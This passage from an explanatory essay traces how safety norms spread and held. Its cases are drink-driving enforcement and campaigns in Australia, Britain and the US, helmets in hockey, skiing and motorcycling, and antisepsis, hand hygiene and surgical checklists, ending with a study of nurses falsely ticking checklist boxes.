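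From December 1968, the Australian state of New South Wales had a law much like Britain's, according to CarAdvice's *NSW Police commemorate 40th anniversary of RBT*. Police could test drivers only after an accident or an offence, or on suspicion. On 17 December 1982 the state began a three-year trial of random breath testing, which let police stop and test any driver at any time. Police carried out about a million tests in the first year, when the state had three million licensed drivers. That was more than a hundred times as many tests per person as in Britain in 1970. The state also advertised the tests heavily.

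*The Impact on Accidents of Random Breath Testing in New South Wales* (Homel, McKay and Henstridge) analysed daily accident counts from 1976 to 1992. The statistical model allowed for rain, holidays, the economy, the number of licensed drivers and an earlier cut in the legal alcohol limit from 0.08 to 0.05. The study compared single-vehicle accidents at night, the type most likely to involve alcohol, with a control group of daytime collisions on school days.

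| Type of accident | Estimated initial change | How long the initial effect lasted |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | −48% | 2 to 4.5 months |
| All serious | −19% | About 15 months |
| Single-vehicle at night | −24% | Nearly five years |
| Daytime collisions on school days | −0.1% | No effect |

The large drop in fatal accidents was therefore short-lived, and the evidence for a lasting effect comes mainly from night-time accidents. In the model, there were also fewer night-time accidents when police tested more drivers, and the effect grew after police increased testing at the end of 1987. Homel and colleagues could not separate the effect of the tests from that of the advertising, because campaigns tended to run when accidents were common anyway. Figures that a British minister gave Parliament also suggest a lasting effect (Hansard, 1991). Among drivers killed in New South Wales, the share over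 the limit fell after 1982 and then stayed at about its new level.

Random testing removed the main cause of the British relapse, which was that under the 1967 Act drivers who had been drinking could expect to avoid a test by driving carefully. When police could stop any car, careful driving gave no protection. Sober drivers were tested too, which constantly reminded them of the police. The Click It or Ticket seat-belt checkpoints also relied on visible policing.

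The criminologist Ross Homel argued that the tests also changed what happened in the pub. Australian drinkers often buy rounds, so a man who stops at one beer may look unfriendly or timid to his companions. After December 1982, he could say that he might be tested on the way home. His friends could believe this excuse because most of them had seen the police at the roadside, and it blamed the police rather than criticizing his friends' drinking. In terms of Andreoni and colleagues' experiment, random testing reduced the penalty for being the first to deviate. Homel tested his account of deterrence in *Policing the drink driver* (1986), but his surveys came from the first four months, too early to tell whether drinkers would still refuse the extra beer once the tests were no longer new.

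New South Wales has never stopped testing drivers, so it is unclear whether disapproval alone would now keep drunk drivers off its roads. Police there carried out 123 million breath tests in the first forty years of testing. A stricter limit may do little by itself. Scotland lowered its limit from 80 to 50 milligrams of alcohol per 100 millilitres of blood in December 2014, but Francesconi and James (2021), in *None for the Road?*, found no effect on drink-driving or collisions. They attribute this mainly to weak enforcement and a lack of cheap alternatives to driving.

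### Thirty years of British campaigns

From 1979 the British government ran advertisements every Christmas, and later every summer too, rather than adopting random testing on the Australian scale. At first the advertisements warned young men about the effects of alcohol and the risk of being caught. In 1987 the campaign began to address society as a whole and tried to make people disgusted by drink-drivers. Actors played children learning of a classmate's death, and a 1990 film included the line "How am I supposed to explain that you killed a little boy?" (Channel 4 News, 2014).

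The tracking surveys show how male drivers' conduct and opinions changed:

| British male drivers | 1979–80 | 1986–87 | 1992–93 | 1996–97 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drove after drinking any alcohol | 51% | 37% | 35% | 23% |
| Found some drink-driving hard to avoid with any social life | 61% | 51% | 30% | – |
| Said people they knew were criticising drink-drivers more often | – | 72% | 82% | – |
| Thought it wrong to drive after even a couple of drinks | – | – | 69% | 78% |

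(The opinion figures in the last three columns are from 1986, 1992 and 1996.)

Behaviour changed first. In the early 1980s driving after drinking fell by 14 percentage points, while the share of people who felt it was hard to avoid fell by ten. After 1986 that share fell by another 21 points, but behaviour hardly changed for several years. Among young men, however, the share who drove after six or more units of alcohol fell from 12% in 1986–87 to 5% three years later, just as the new advertisements appeared.

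It is hard to say how much of this the advertising caused. In surveys just before and after the 1987 campaign, the share of men who found drink-driving hard to avoid fell by nine points, but no later campaign up to 1992 moved the figure by more than three. Bullmore and Watkins also used a statistical model to estimate that the advertising prevented 12,305 deaths and serious injuries between 1988 and 2009. The model is based on drink-driving's share of all such casualties, which removes the effect of safer cars and roads if these protect drunk and sober people equally. It also adjusts for breath tests, unemployment, the weather and a 1991 law that introduced prison sentences of up to five years for killing someone while driving drunk. But the advertisements ran nationwide, so there was no region without them for comparison. Bullmore and Watkins worked for Leo Burnett, the agency that had run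 the campaign since 2004, so they had an interest in the result. Still, they found no immediate effect from the first eight years of advertising, and they left two years out of their value-for-money estimates because they could not separate the campaign's effect from that of the 1991 law.

By 2014 most people considered drink-driving shameful. In a government survey of 2,000 people, 91% called it unacceptable and 92% said they would be ashamed if caught. Planet Radio's *Fifty Years Of Drink-Drive Adverts Hit Home* adds that 88% would look down on someone who did it. Many news reports compared these figures with the half of male drivers who had admitted drinking and driving every week in 1979. That exaggerates the change, because it compares opinions with behaviour, and the older figure appears to include driving after one legal drink. The closest thing to a repeated measure of shame covers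 a shorter period. Between the first tracking survey and 1987, the share of young men who thought being caught was just bad luck fell from 55% to 26%. Stigma also makes people less willing to admit to drink-driving, as it does with using AI at work. Until 1997 the tracking surveys got around this by asking separately where people had been drinking and how they had got home.

Disapproval of drink-driving could spread without people applying it to themselves, because few recognised themselves in the drunk driver they condemned. In the 1990s interviewers found that young men condemned drink-driving but thought a drink-driver was someone obviously drunk, so they saw no contradiction in driving home after a "quick drink". The encyclopedia article *Drinking and Driving* describes a similar divide in American attitudes, between the social drinker who knows his limits and the villainous "killer drunk".

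### Mothers Against Drunk Driving and the designated driver

In the United States, bereaved families did much to make the drunk driver a villain. Candace Lightner founded Mothers Against Drunk Driving (MADD) in California in 1980, after a driver with earlier drink-driving convictions killed her 13-year-old daughter, Cari. Its members told legislators and reporters about their own children, which made it hard to call drunk drivers merely unlucky. They also lobbied for stiffer penalties and a higher drinking age. In 1984 Congress voted to withhold some highway money from states that let people under 21 buy alcohol.

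In 1988 the Harvard Alcohol Project took a gentler approach, led by Jay Winsten of the Harvard School of Public Health. He persuaded television networks and Hollywood studios to write the designated driver, a member of the group who agrees not to drink, into popular series such as *Cheers*. Like the Australian breath tests, this role gave people an acceptable reason to refuse a drink. The series also showed viewers sober drivers, whom they might not have noticed in a real bar.

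Researchers cannot say how much the designated-driver project or MADD contributed to the later decline in deaths. Network television showed the designated-driver scripts to the whole country at once, leaving no region without them for comparison, and the last states raised their drinking age to 21 in the year the project began. MADD's chapters opened at different times, so places with and without them could be compared, but a chapter is most likely to form where people are already angry about drink-driving. Adjusting for changes in the law would also remove part of MADD's effect, since MADD had campaigned for those laws.

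Seat belts also make the figures harder to interpret. Many more American drivers began wearing them during the 1980s, so more people survived crashes of every kind. Drunk drivers benefit less, because fewer of them wear belts. According to NHTSA's *Alcohol-Impaired Driving* (2026), 64% of the alcohol-impaired drivers of cars and light trucks who died in 2024 were not wearing a belt, compared with 41% of those who had drunk nothing. Rising belt use therefore reduces the number of drink-driving deaths even if nobody drinks less, but it can raise their share of all road deaths.

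### What other health campaigns had in common

NHTSA's *Establishing Anti-DWI Standards of Behavior* (1995) asked how campaigns against smoking, drugs and AIDS had changed norms, and whether the same methods would work against driving while intoxicated (DWI). Researchers interviewed people who had worked on the campaigns and experts on norms. They agreed that no single measure had been enough. For smoking, the change began when broadcasters had to air warnings about tobacco. Programmes to help people quit followed, then higher taxes, and then laws that restricted smokers and defined non-smokers' rights.

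The rights of bystanders may explain why smoking is such a close parallel to drink-driving. A smoker who harms only himself can tell others to mind their own business, but people who breathe his smoke can object that he is harming them too. NHTSA recommended a similar message for drink-driving, that everyone has a right to protection from impaired drivers. MADD had argued this since 1980.

The experts also thought that people overestimate how common drink-driving is. A drunk man looking for his keys attracts attention, while people who take a taxi leave unnoticed. They advised telling the public how many drinkers already leave the car behind. This fits Andreoni and colleagues' finding that groups often abandoned an old norm once they learned what most members wanted. But the study relied on interviews and did not test its recommendations on drivers.

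### Whether the decline has held

In Britain, the share of road deaths involving drink-driving fell in the 1980s and has stayed lower, but it has improved little in more than thirty years. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties in Great Britain, drink-drive collisions* (2026) estimates that 26% of road deaths in 1979 were in collisions involving a driver over the alcohol limit. The share fell to 21% in 1984 and 15% in 1989, and has varied between 12% and 18% since. In 2024 it was 14%, or about 220 deaths. That was 16% fewer deaths than in 2023, but the estimate is uncertain enough that the fall could be due to chance, and the 2022 figure was the highest since 2009.

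Disapproval kept growing after 1989, but drink-driving's share of deaths fell no further. That share had taken about 22 years from the 1967 Act to reach its present level, and thirty years from 1959, when the Medical Research Council published experiments on how small doses of alcohol affect a skill like driving. The comparable change in seat-belt use took a month from the law and 21 years from the first British survey.

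American progress has been less secure. Nearly half of road deaths involved an alcohol-impaired driver in 1982, compared with 30% in 2024. But the number killed in such crashes rose from 10,196 in 2019 to 13,599 in 2021, and was still 11,904 in 2024, 17% higher than in 2019, according to MADD's *Drunk Driving Deaths Accounted for 30% of All Traffic Fatalities in 2024*. Americans drove more in some of those years, but deaths per 100 million miles also rose, from 0.31 to 0.36.

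About 68% of the people killed in drink-driving crashes in 2024 died in crashes where a driver had a blood alcohol level of at least 0.15, nearly twice the usual American limit of 0.08. Drivers that drunk fit the public image of a drink-driver, so they almost certainly know about the stigma. Some are probably dependent on alcohol, and others may not decide to drive until they are too drunk to care what anyone thinks.

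## Helmets in hockey, skiing and motorcycling

A helmet, like a seat belt, mostly protects the person wearing it. Professional ice hockey players adopted helmets under a league rule, American skiers adopted them with almost no law, and American motorcyclists were subject to helmet laws that many states later repealed. The repeals show whether people keep up a practice once the law no longer requires it, a question that the histories of seat belts and drink-driving leave largely open.

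### Why hockey players skated bareheaded

In 1969 Teddy Green of the Boston Bruins suffered a brain injury when he was hit with a hockey stick. *Newsweek* then reported why other players still would not wear helmets. Bobby Hull, the Chicago star, blamed vanity. Some players believed a helmet would make them play worse, and others feared ridicule. One player said it was foolish not to wear a helmet, but he went without one because the others did. He added that nobody would mind if the league required helmets.

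Schelling (1973) opened *Hockey Helmets, Concealed Weapons, and Daylight Saving* with these remarks, then analysed either-or choices in which one person's decision affects what others gain or lose. According to a Taipei Times column on his work (2005), hockey players almost always favour a helmet rule when they vote by secret ballot.

The table below illustrates the argument with invented numbers. A helmet's protection is worth 2 points to the player wearing it. When a bareheaded player plays against a helmeted one, the bareheaded player gains 3 points from a competitive edge, such as seeing and hearing slightly better, and the helmeted player loses 3.

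| The player's own payoff (illustrative numbers) | Opponent is bareheaded | Opponent wears a helmet |
|---|---|---|
| Player is bareheaded | 0 | 3 |
| Player wears a helmet | −1 | 2 |

The player is one point better off bareheaded whatever the opponent does. The opponent reasons the same way, so both go bareheaded and end up with 0, although both would have 2 if they wore helmets. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. In that situation, a player can sensibly vote to make helmets compulsory and skate bareheaded until the rule passes.

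Schelling extended the analysis to large groups. Suppose each player in a league meets helmeted and bareheaded opponents in proportion to their numbers. Once more than a third of the league wears helmets, the wearers are better off than when nobody wore one. But each of them would gain a point by taking his helmet off, so without a rule they would stop wearing them.

Ridicule works differently from a competitive edge. Schelling observed that a voluntary helmet may look cowardly, but nobody thinks a baseball player timid for wearing the batting helmet his league requires. If 2 of the 3 points a helmeted player loses come from the mockery of bareheaded opponents, and only 1 from the competitive edge, the 3 in the table becomes 1 and the other numbers stay the same. Against a helmeted opponent, a player then does better with a helmet (2 points) than without (1 point). This version has a tipping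 point at half the league, beyond which helmets spread without a rule.

The two versions also lead to different predictions about repeal. If helmets put players at a real disadvantage, players will take them off as soon as the league allows it. If the main obstacle was ridicule, a rule can get everyone to wear helmets and then no longer be needed.

### Exempting existing players

The National Hockey League (NHL) made helmets compulsory in 1979 but exempted the players already in the league, according to the Tri-City News. Many players already wore helmets by then. Craig MacTavish, the last to play without one, retired in 1997, so it took 18 years for every player in the league to wear a helmet.

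An exemption like this removes opposition from the people who would have to change their habits, but the speed of change then depends on how long they stay. If a tenth of the exempt players left each year and none of the rest changed their minds, about half would remain after seven years and 15% after 18. The league used the same kind of exemption in 2013, when it made visors compulsory for new players.

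It has now done so again for neck guards. In October 2023, Adam Johnson, a former NHL player, died after a skate cut his neck during a match for England's Nottingham Panthers. The International Ice Hockey Federation (IIHF) and USA Hockey introduced neck-guard requirements within months, according to RMNB's *NHL will reportedly mandate neck guards for new players starting in 2026-27*. A year after Johnson's death, the American Hockey League, the top development league below the NHL, required neck protection for all its skaters and officials, according to ABC News' *American Hockey League mandates neck protection this season*.

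The NHL left the decision to its players for longer. In the 2024–25 season only 55 of them, fewer than two per club, chose to wear neck guards, according to Puck Prose's *What we already know about the NHL's new CBA agreement*. The Hockey News reports that a new collective agreement between the league and the players' union took effect on 16 September 2026 and makes neck guards compulsory for new players. Anyone who had played an NHL game before this season is exempt, according to Morton (2025), in *Neck guards to be mandated for new players starting in 2026-2027*. OutKick's *NHL Stars Forced To Wear Neck Guards At 2026 Winter Olympics* describes an IIHF rule that required the league's established stars to wear them at the Games in February 2026. They could take them off when they returned to their clubs.

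Johnson's death was an exemplar, a well-known case that makes a practice or its absence noticeable. It led governing bodies to act within months, but few NHL players changed what they wore. Green's injury had a similarly weak effect on his teammate Don Awrey. Awrey told *Newsweek* that he was going to start wearing a helmet and didn't care what anybody said, but Schelling remarked that people who watched the Bruins on television knew he didn't wear one.

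Players' attitudes to neck guards don't fit Schelling's argument as well as their attitudes to helmets did. In a poll by The Athletic, 78% of players opposed a league-wide requirement, the Tri-City News reports. If they had faced a prisoner's dilemma, most would have wanted one. Perhaps they think a cut to the neck is too unlikely to justify the discomfort. Jayson Megna, for example, found that his neck protection made his visor fog up. The exemption made the rule easier for the union to accept because its members at the time would never have to follow it. Neck guards may reach every player in less than the 18 years helmets took, since many new players will arrive from leagues where they already wore them.

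### Skiing and the celebrity accidents

Recreational skiers have no league to set rules for them, and legislators have mostly not required them to wear helmets. New Jersey is the only American state with a ski-helmet law, which dates from 2011 and covers only people under 18, according to SnowBrains' *From Trend to Necessity*. Many ski areas require helmets for their employees and for guests taking lessons. Before helmets became common among skiers, staff at the CPSC, the federal consumer-safety agency, estimated from 1997 injuries that helmets could prevent or reduce the severity of 44% of head injuries in adults and 53% in children under 15.

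The National Ski Areas Association (NSAA), the industry's trade body, surveys skiers and snowboarders every year and records whether they are wearing a helmet when interviewed. NSAA's *Helmet Safety* gives the figures for 2002/03 and 2023/24. Poynter (2010), First Tracks Online, Claims Journal (2013) and Unofficial Networks reported the association's results for the other seasons in the table.

| Season | Skiers and snowboarders wearing helmets | Average change per season since the previous row |
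|---|---|---|
| 2002/03 | 25% | – |
| 2007/08 | 43% | +3.6 points |
| 2008/09 | 48% | +5 points |
| 2009/10 | 56% | +8 points |
| 2010/11 | about 60% | +4 points |
| 2011/12 | 67% | +7 points |
| 2023/24 | 90% | +1.9 points |
| 2024/25 | 91% | +1 point |

People often credit the rise in ski helmet use to two accidents. The actress Natasha Richardson died in March 2009 after falling on a beginners' slope in Quebec without a helmet. In December 2013 the racing driver Michael Schumacher suffered a severe brain injury while skiing in France, although he was wearing a helmet.

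Helmet use had already risen 23 percentage points by the 2008/09 season, which was nearly over when Richardson died. It rose another eight points the next season, the largest gain in the table and three points more than the year before. Her death may have contributed, but the snowboarder Kevin Pearce, an Olympic hopeful, suffered severe head injuries that same season, and the survey cannot distinguish the effects of the two accidents. Use also rose seven points two seasons later. Richardson's death can plausibly account for only a few points of the 66-point rise.

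The evidence that Schumacher's accident sped up helmet adoption is weaker. Two thirds of skiers already wore helmets before it, and growth was slower afterwards. Some slowing was inevitable because fewer skiers were left to start wearing helmets. The ratio of helmeted to bareheaded skiers, which allows for this, grew by about 18% a year in the five seasons to 2007/08, but by only about 13% a year between 2011/12 and 2023/24. The long average could hide a brief jump in 2014, but the accident did not produce a lasting acceleration.

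Children took up helmets first. In 2002, 63% of those aged nine or under wore them, compared with about a third of all under-18s and a quarter of skiers overall. Some parents then had to wear one to set an example. One father from Illinois told Vail Daily's *Mountain Pulse* that he started when his daughter began skiing, because he could not have persuaded her to wear a helmet otherwise. The association's president credited the resorts, parents and local medical groups.

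The survey's age groups suggest that the rise was more than the generational shift Unofficial Networks describes. In 2024/25, 92% of skiers aged 65 or over wore helmets, the same share as among those aged 18 to 24. The older group were already in their forties or beyond in 2002/03, when only a quarter of all skiers wore helmets, so many of them must have started wearing one as adults. In the NHL, by contrast, helmet use became universal only when the last players without helmets retired.

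Recreational skiers also didn't face the competitive handicap in Schelling's argument, because they had no opponents. One skier told Claims Journal that his helmet was warmer than a stocking cap. The main drawback was probably how helmets looked, and that mattered less as more people wore them. This resembles the ridicule version of the payoff table, in which helmets can spread without a rule once enough people have them. But helmet use among skiers rose steadily, with no sign of a sudden increase once a particular share of skiers wore them.

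### Motorcycle helmets after repeal

Motorcyclists faced much stronger compulsion. In 1967 the federal government made certain highway safety funds conditional on states requiring every rider to wear a helmet. By 1975 all but three states had complied, according to GHSA, the association of state highway safety offices. Congress ended the financial penalties in 1976, and states began to limit their laws to young or novice riders. Some states changed their laws more than once. Michigan was the first to repeal its law, in 1968, according to Claims Journal's *State by State Look at Motorcycle and Bicycle Helmet Use Laws* (2013). It later restored the law, then loosened it in 2012.

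Florida required all motorcycle riders to wear helmets for more than thirty years. From July 2000 it let people aged 21 or over ride without one if they had at least $10,000 of medical insurance. Roadside observers found nearly every rider wearing a helmet of some kind in 1998, but only about half by 2002.

Within two years of the repeal, the helmet norm had failed for about half of Florida's riders. The spelling model's century-long fade does not apply here, because motorcyclists who disliked heat, weight or being told what to do had a reason to stop wearing helmets on the first day. Nearly all riders had obeyed the law for decades, so roadside counts before the repeal could not distinguish those who would have worn a helmet anyway from those who wore one only because of the law.

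The drop is only a rough measure of conviction. Young and uninsured riders still had to wear helmets, so some of the half who kept wearing them were obeying the law. Repeal may also have attracted new riders or visitors who had stayed away because they disliked helmets. Schelling thought motorcyclists probably wore helmets "more gladly" in states that required them, because a compulsory helmet did not make them look timid. If so, some Florida riders may have been content to wear one under the law and taken it off after repeal because wearing it looked like a choice again.

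Motorcycle helmet use in the United States has risen unevenly since 2005. Glassbrenner (2005), in *Motorcycle Helmet Use in 2005*, reported that 48% of riders and passengers wore helmets that met federal safety standards, ten percentage points lower than the year before. The figure was 67% in 2009 and 54% in 2010, according to NHTSA's *Motorcycle Helmet Use in 2010* (2010). It reached 73.8% in 2023, the highest on record and still the latest figure available when NHTSA published *Motorcycles* (2026) in July 2026. However, the 2023 survey observed only 945 motorcyclists, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 66.3% to 80.1%. Chance is unlikely to explain the rise since 2005, but year-to-year changes are weak evidence about norms.

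NHTSA's *Motorcycle Helmet Use in 2023* (2024) also compares states by their laws:

| Motorcyclists observed in 2023 | States requiring helmets for all | Other states |
|---|---|---|
| Helmet meeting federal standards | 82.7% | 65.9% |
| Helmet not meeting them | 11.6% | 6.0% |
| No helmet | about 6% | about 28% |

Nearly three quarters of motorcyclists in the second group of states wear a helmet of some kind, although the law doesn't require most adults there to. Many riders therefore have other reasons to wear one, or ride with people who expect it. The rate is still well below the 91% of skiers who wear helmets, even though a motorcycle crash is usually far more dangerous than a fall on a ski slope. Skiers may have found it easier to see a helmet as ordinary equipment because they never had a general helmet law to resent or to celebrate repealing.

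Some riders seem to obey helmet laws only in appearance, by wearing helmets that fail the standard. A thin shell may satisfy a police officer at a distance while giving little protection. In states that require helmets for everyone, about one in eight helmeted riders wore a noncompliant helmet, compared with about one in twelve elsewhere. The survey is too small to be confident of the difference, but it is what one would expect if some riders wore helmets mainly to avoid a ticket.

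As of April 2026, 17 states and the District of Columbia required helmets for all motorcycle riders, according to the National Safety Council's *Motorcycle Helmets*, down from 18 states and the District in 2023. Teoh (2025) estimated in *The human cost of allowing unhelmeted motorcycling in the United States* that about 22,000 fewer motorcyclists would have died between 1976 and 2022 if every state had kept such a law. That is 11% of all motorcyclist deaths in the period, according to IIHS's *All-rider motorcycle helmet laws*. The estimate assumes that riders in the other states would have worn helmets as often as riders in states that required them.

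## Antisepsis, hand washing and surgical checklists

Clean hands in an operating theatre mainly protect the patient, whereas a seat belt or helmet mainly protects the wearer. Surgeons have a professional duty to keep patients from harm, yet they took about a generation to accept antisepsis, and many hospital staff still don't clean their hands when they should. Surgeons accepted the surgical checklist much faster, at least according to hospital records.

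### Ether and carbolic acid

On 16 October 1846 the dentist William Morton gave ether to a man having a tumour cut from his jaw at Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston. A surgeon there published a report a month later. By mid-December surgeons in Paris and London were using ether, and by the following June it had reached most regions of the world. Nearly every hospital in America and Britain adopted anaesthesia within seven years, according to Atul Gawande's *Slow Ideas* (2013).

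Infection was surgery's other great problem, and killed as many as half the patients who had major operations. In 1867 the British surgeon Joseph Lister reported in *The Lancet* that he had greatly reduced it by cleaning hands, instruments and wounds with carbolic acid. Two decades later, a trainee at the same Boston hospital saw surgeons soak their instruments in the acid but barely wash their hands. They still operated in black frock coats stiff with the blood of earlier patients. This unsafe habit raised a surgeon's standing because a filthy coat was seen as a sign of a busy practice.

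Gawande rejects several explanations for why anaesthesia spread faster than antisepsis, because they apply to both. Both discoveries promised to attract paying patients, contradicted what surgeons believed and were fiddly to use. Early inhalers, for example, needed constant adjustment. He points instead to two differences. Pain was visible and immediate, whereas germs were invisible and killed patients days after the operation. Anaesthesia also made the surgeon's work easier, because the patient no longer screamed and struggled, but antisepsis made it harder. Lister's method required surgeons to work in a mist of carbolic acid, which burned their hands.

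Historians of surgery have qualified both halves of this comparison. News of ether spread in months, but Martin Pernick found in *A Calculus of Suffering* (1985) that American surgeons spent decades choosing which patients to anaesthetise. Between 1853 and 1862, the Pennsylvania Hospital still performed about a third of its major limb amputations without anaesthesia.

Michael Worboys, in *Spreading Germs* (2000), shows that antisepsis was still changing while surgeons were deciding whether to adopt it. Lister kept revising his technique and gave up the carbolic spray in 1890. Some of his rivals had good results with soap, water and general cleanliness. Lister's evidence was also thin by modern standards. In his best-known figures, 16 of 35 amputation patients died before he introduced the method and 6 of 40 died afterwards, with no comparison group. Some caution was therefore reasonable.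 The blog post *The spread of medical innovations* makes a similar point about medicine today, citing a review of ten years of a leading journal that found many articles suggesting current practices did not work.

Gawande's two differences probably explain why antisepsis spread more slowly than anaesthesia, but not why it spread faster in some countries than in others. Germs were equally invisible in every country, and the acid burned just as much. Yet Richard von Volkmann adopted Lister's method in Halle in 1872, and other German surgeons followed within a few years, while many in London and the United States held out.

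### Semmelweis and the offence of being blamed

Another drawback of antisepsis, compared with anaesthesia, was that a surgeon who accepted Lister's argument had to conclude that his own hands and instruments had probably killed people. Taking up ether did not require him to blame himself for his earlier patients' pain, because nobody could have prevented it.

Ignaz Semmelweis had asked doctors to accept the same thing twenty years earlier. He worked at the Vienna General Hospital, which had two maternity clinics. In 1846 about 11% of the mothers died in the clinic where doctors and medical students delivered babies, compared with about 3% in the clinic run by midwives. The students came to the wards after dissecting corpses. Semmelweis concluded that they were carrying deadly matter on their hands, and in May 1847 he made them wash in a solution of chlorinated lime. In 1848 the death rate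 in the doctors' clinic was just over 1%.

Many senior obstetricians rejected Semmelweis's explanation, and some resented it. He acknowledged that he had himself carried the infection to patients, but in the 1860s he wrote open letters calling his opponents murderers, which gave them a reason to defend their reputations instead of examining his figures.

Offence was only one reason hand washing spread slowly. Semmelweis did not publish a full account until 1861, and he insisted on a single cause for a disease that his colleagues thought had several. He also had no germ theory to explain how an invisible residue could kill. His case is therefore weak evidence that blame alone can delay a practice for decades, but it does suggest that people are less likely to act on evidence of harm when doing so means admitting they caused it.

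### Hand washing in modern hospitals

Doctors now accept germ theory but still often fail to clean their hands, so disbelief was not the only obstacle. *Systematic Review of Studies on Compliance with Hand Hygiene Guidelines in Hospital Care* (Erasmus et al., 2010) combined 96 studies and found a median compliance of 40%. Doctors cleaned their hands on 32% of the occasions when they should have, and nurses on 48%.

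Compliance with hand washing was 21% before contact with a patient and 47% afterwards. Washing beforehand protects only the patient, while washing afterwards also protects the person who washes. Visible dirt and disgust may also contribute to the difference, but either way staff washed less often when the benefit went to somebody else and nobody could see the danger.

Lambe and colleagues (2019), in *Hand Hygiene Compliance in the ICU*, reviewed 61 later studies of intensive care units and found higher average compliance, about 60%. The average was 64.5% in high-income countries but only 9.1% in low-income ones, where sinks, water and alcohol rub are often scarce. The two reviews cover different kinds of ward, so the difference between 40% and 60% does not show that compliance improved. Both also rely heavily on observers whom staff could see, and people tend to behave better when they know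 someone is watching (the Hawthorne effect).

Scarcity is not the whole explanation in poor countries either. In community hospitals that Gawande visited in northern India, 4% of birth attendants washed their hands for examinations and deliveries. One experienced nurse there wrapped a newborn separately from his mother in a freezing room, although she had learned on a course that skin-to-skin contact, which costs nothing, keeps babies warm. A slightly cold baby looks healthy, and if he later falls ill, he is at home, where the nurse never sees him.

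### The checklist in eight hospitals

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) produced a 19-item checklist for operating teams to go through aloud before the anaesthetic, before the first cut and before the patient leaves the room. Some items are reminders to check things, such as whether the patient has had antibiotics within the past hour. Others are meant to make people talk. Everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the surgeon says how much blood the patient may lose.

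Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, tested the checklist in eight hospitals, in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. Each hospital chose one to four operating rooms. Trained staff recorded deaths and complications among patients who had surgery in those rooms, for up to 30 days after the operation, first without the checklist and then with it. Complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0% of patients and deaths from 1.5% to 0.8%, or from roughly 56 deaths to 32. The researchers did not assign the checklist at random, because staff who had used it in one room would have carried its practices into others.

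It is not obvious how the checklist achieved this. At one hospital in a poorer country, the fall in wound infections from 20.5% to 3.6% is easy to explain, because the share of patients who received antibiotics at the right time rose from 30% to 96%. But at another hospital, in a rich country, complications fell from 11.6% to 7.0% even though the share of patients for whom teams carried out all six of the safety steps that the researchers tracked stayed at 94%. Better communication, chance or the Hawthorne effect, in which people act differently because they know they are being studied, could account for this. Results were no different when a data collector was in the room, but the teams knew about the study either way.

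Governments acted on the first study. Britain's health service started a national programme within weeks. The Canadian province of Ontario announced that it would publish each hospital's rate of checklist use from July 2010. By September 2010, twenty months after Haynes and colleagues published their results, every hospital in the later Ontario study had introduced a checklist. The hospitals reported using it in 92% of operations in spring 2010 and in at least 98% after that. British seat belts took 21 years, counted from the evidence in the same way.

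### Ontario's missing benefit

*Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) used the province's health records to compare two three-month periods at each of 101 hospitals. One period ended three months before the hospital introduced its checklist, and the other began three months after. The study adjusted for patients' age, other illnesses, type of operation and similar factors.

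| | Haynes and colleagues | Urbach and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals | 8 pilot sites in eight countries | 101, nearly all those performing surgery in Ontario |
| Patients before and after | 3,733 and 3,955 | 109,341 and 106,370 |
| Deaths | 1.5% → 0.8% | 0.71% → 0.65% |
| Complications | 11.0% → 7.0% | 3.86% → 3.82% |
| Day surgery | about 10% | 61% |
| Source of complication data | Trained collectors and clinical teams | Administrative records |

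Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. No single hospital had a significant fall in deaths, and high-risk groups such as emergency patients did not clearly benefit.

Gawande, the senior researcher on the eight-hospital study, replied in *When checklists work and when they don't*. He argued that the Ontario study was too small to detect a modest benefit because many of the operations, such as eye surgery, carry almost no risk of death. Urbach and colleagues had said that more than 200,000 operations were plenty. The Ontario estimate is a 9% reduction in the odds of death, with a 95% confidence interval from a 20% reduction to a 3% increase. This rules out anything like the halving of deaths in the eight-hospital study, but not a reduction of 10% or 15%, which would still save many lives.

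Gawande also thought the follow-up was too short. When the US Veterans Administration introduced checklists with a day of team training, deaths took three months to start falling and then kept falling for a year. But in Ontario, longer and shorter comparison periods gave similar results. His third objection was that the province imposed the checklist without team training or any real check on whether staff used it. Ontario did not require team training, but 97 of the 101 hospitals had some special programme or course. Hospitals that introduced the checklist early, and were presumably keener on it, did no better than those that waited for the deadline.

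Later studies found better results where hospitals introduced the checklist more thoroughly. Haugen and colleagues (2015) introduced it in random order across surgical specialties in two Norwegian hospitals. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5% of operations. Deaths also fell, but that could have been due to chance. *Structured implementation of surgical safety checklists to facilitate teamwork and behavior change* (Berry, Edmondson and colleagues, 2017) describes a voluntary twelve-part programme for hospitals in South Carolina. Deaths after inpatient surgery fell from 3.38% to 2.84% in the 14 hospitals that completed it, while the rate in the state's other hospitals rose slightly. But hospitals willing to complete the programme may have been improving anyway.

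Scotland spent several years introducing the checklist, with local champions in every hospital. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a review, describes a study of all Scottish hospital admissions from 2000 to 2014, in which the checklist was associated with a 37% relative fall in surgical deaths. The surgical death rate fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before the checklist and by 0.069 points a year during its introduction, with no similar trend among non-surgical patients. The checklist was part of a wider national safety programme, so the fall can't all be attributed to it. Together, the studies suggest that a checklist helps when it comes with training and support, but they cannot show how much of the benefit hospitals would get from the training alone.

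### How boxes get ticked

The Ontario dispute is largely about whether a reported compliance rate of 98% meant that surgical teams were using the checklist. Paper compliance means meeting a rule on the record without the conduct it was meant to produce. The motorcyclists who wore thin, substandard helmets to satisfy the police did something similar, but police officers could look at the helmets, while Ontario's health ministry saw only a percentage.

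Nancy Baxter, one of the researchers on the Ontario study, later helped investigate how a hospital arrives at such a number. For *Surgical safety checklist compliance process as a moral hazard* (2024), Facey, Baxter and colleagues watched 51 operations at a large Canadian teaching hospital and interviewed its nurses. While the team was still putting one patient to sleep, a nurse showed an observer on her screen that she had already ticked every box, including those for steps that come after the operation. Nurses agreed that the final discussion practically never took place, but the records always showed it as done.

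The nurses had understandable reasons, since an honest record would have caused trouble for them but not for the surgeon who had skipped the step. The hospital had a target of 100% complete charts, and the ministry considered checklist rates when deciding funding but did not audit them. A blank box could be returned to a nurse weeks later as an error to correct, when she had forgotten the operation or had not been in the room. The form allowed nurses to answer "no", but most did not see that as a realistic option. Surgeons generally led the checklist, but nurses had to certify it, and some surgeons were rude when questioned.

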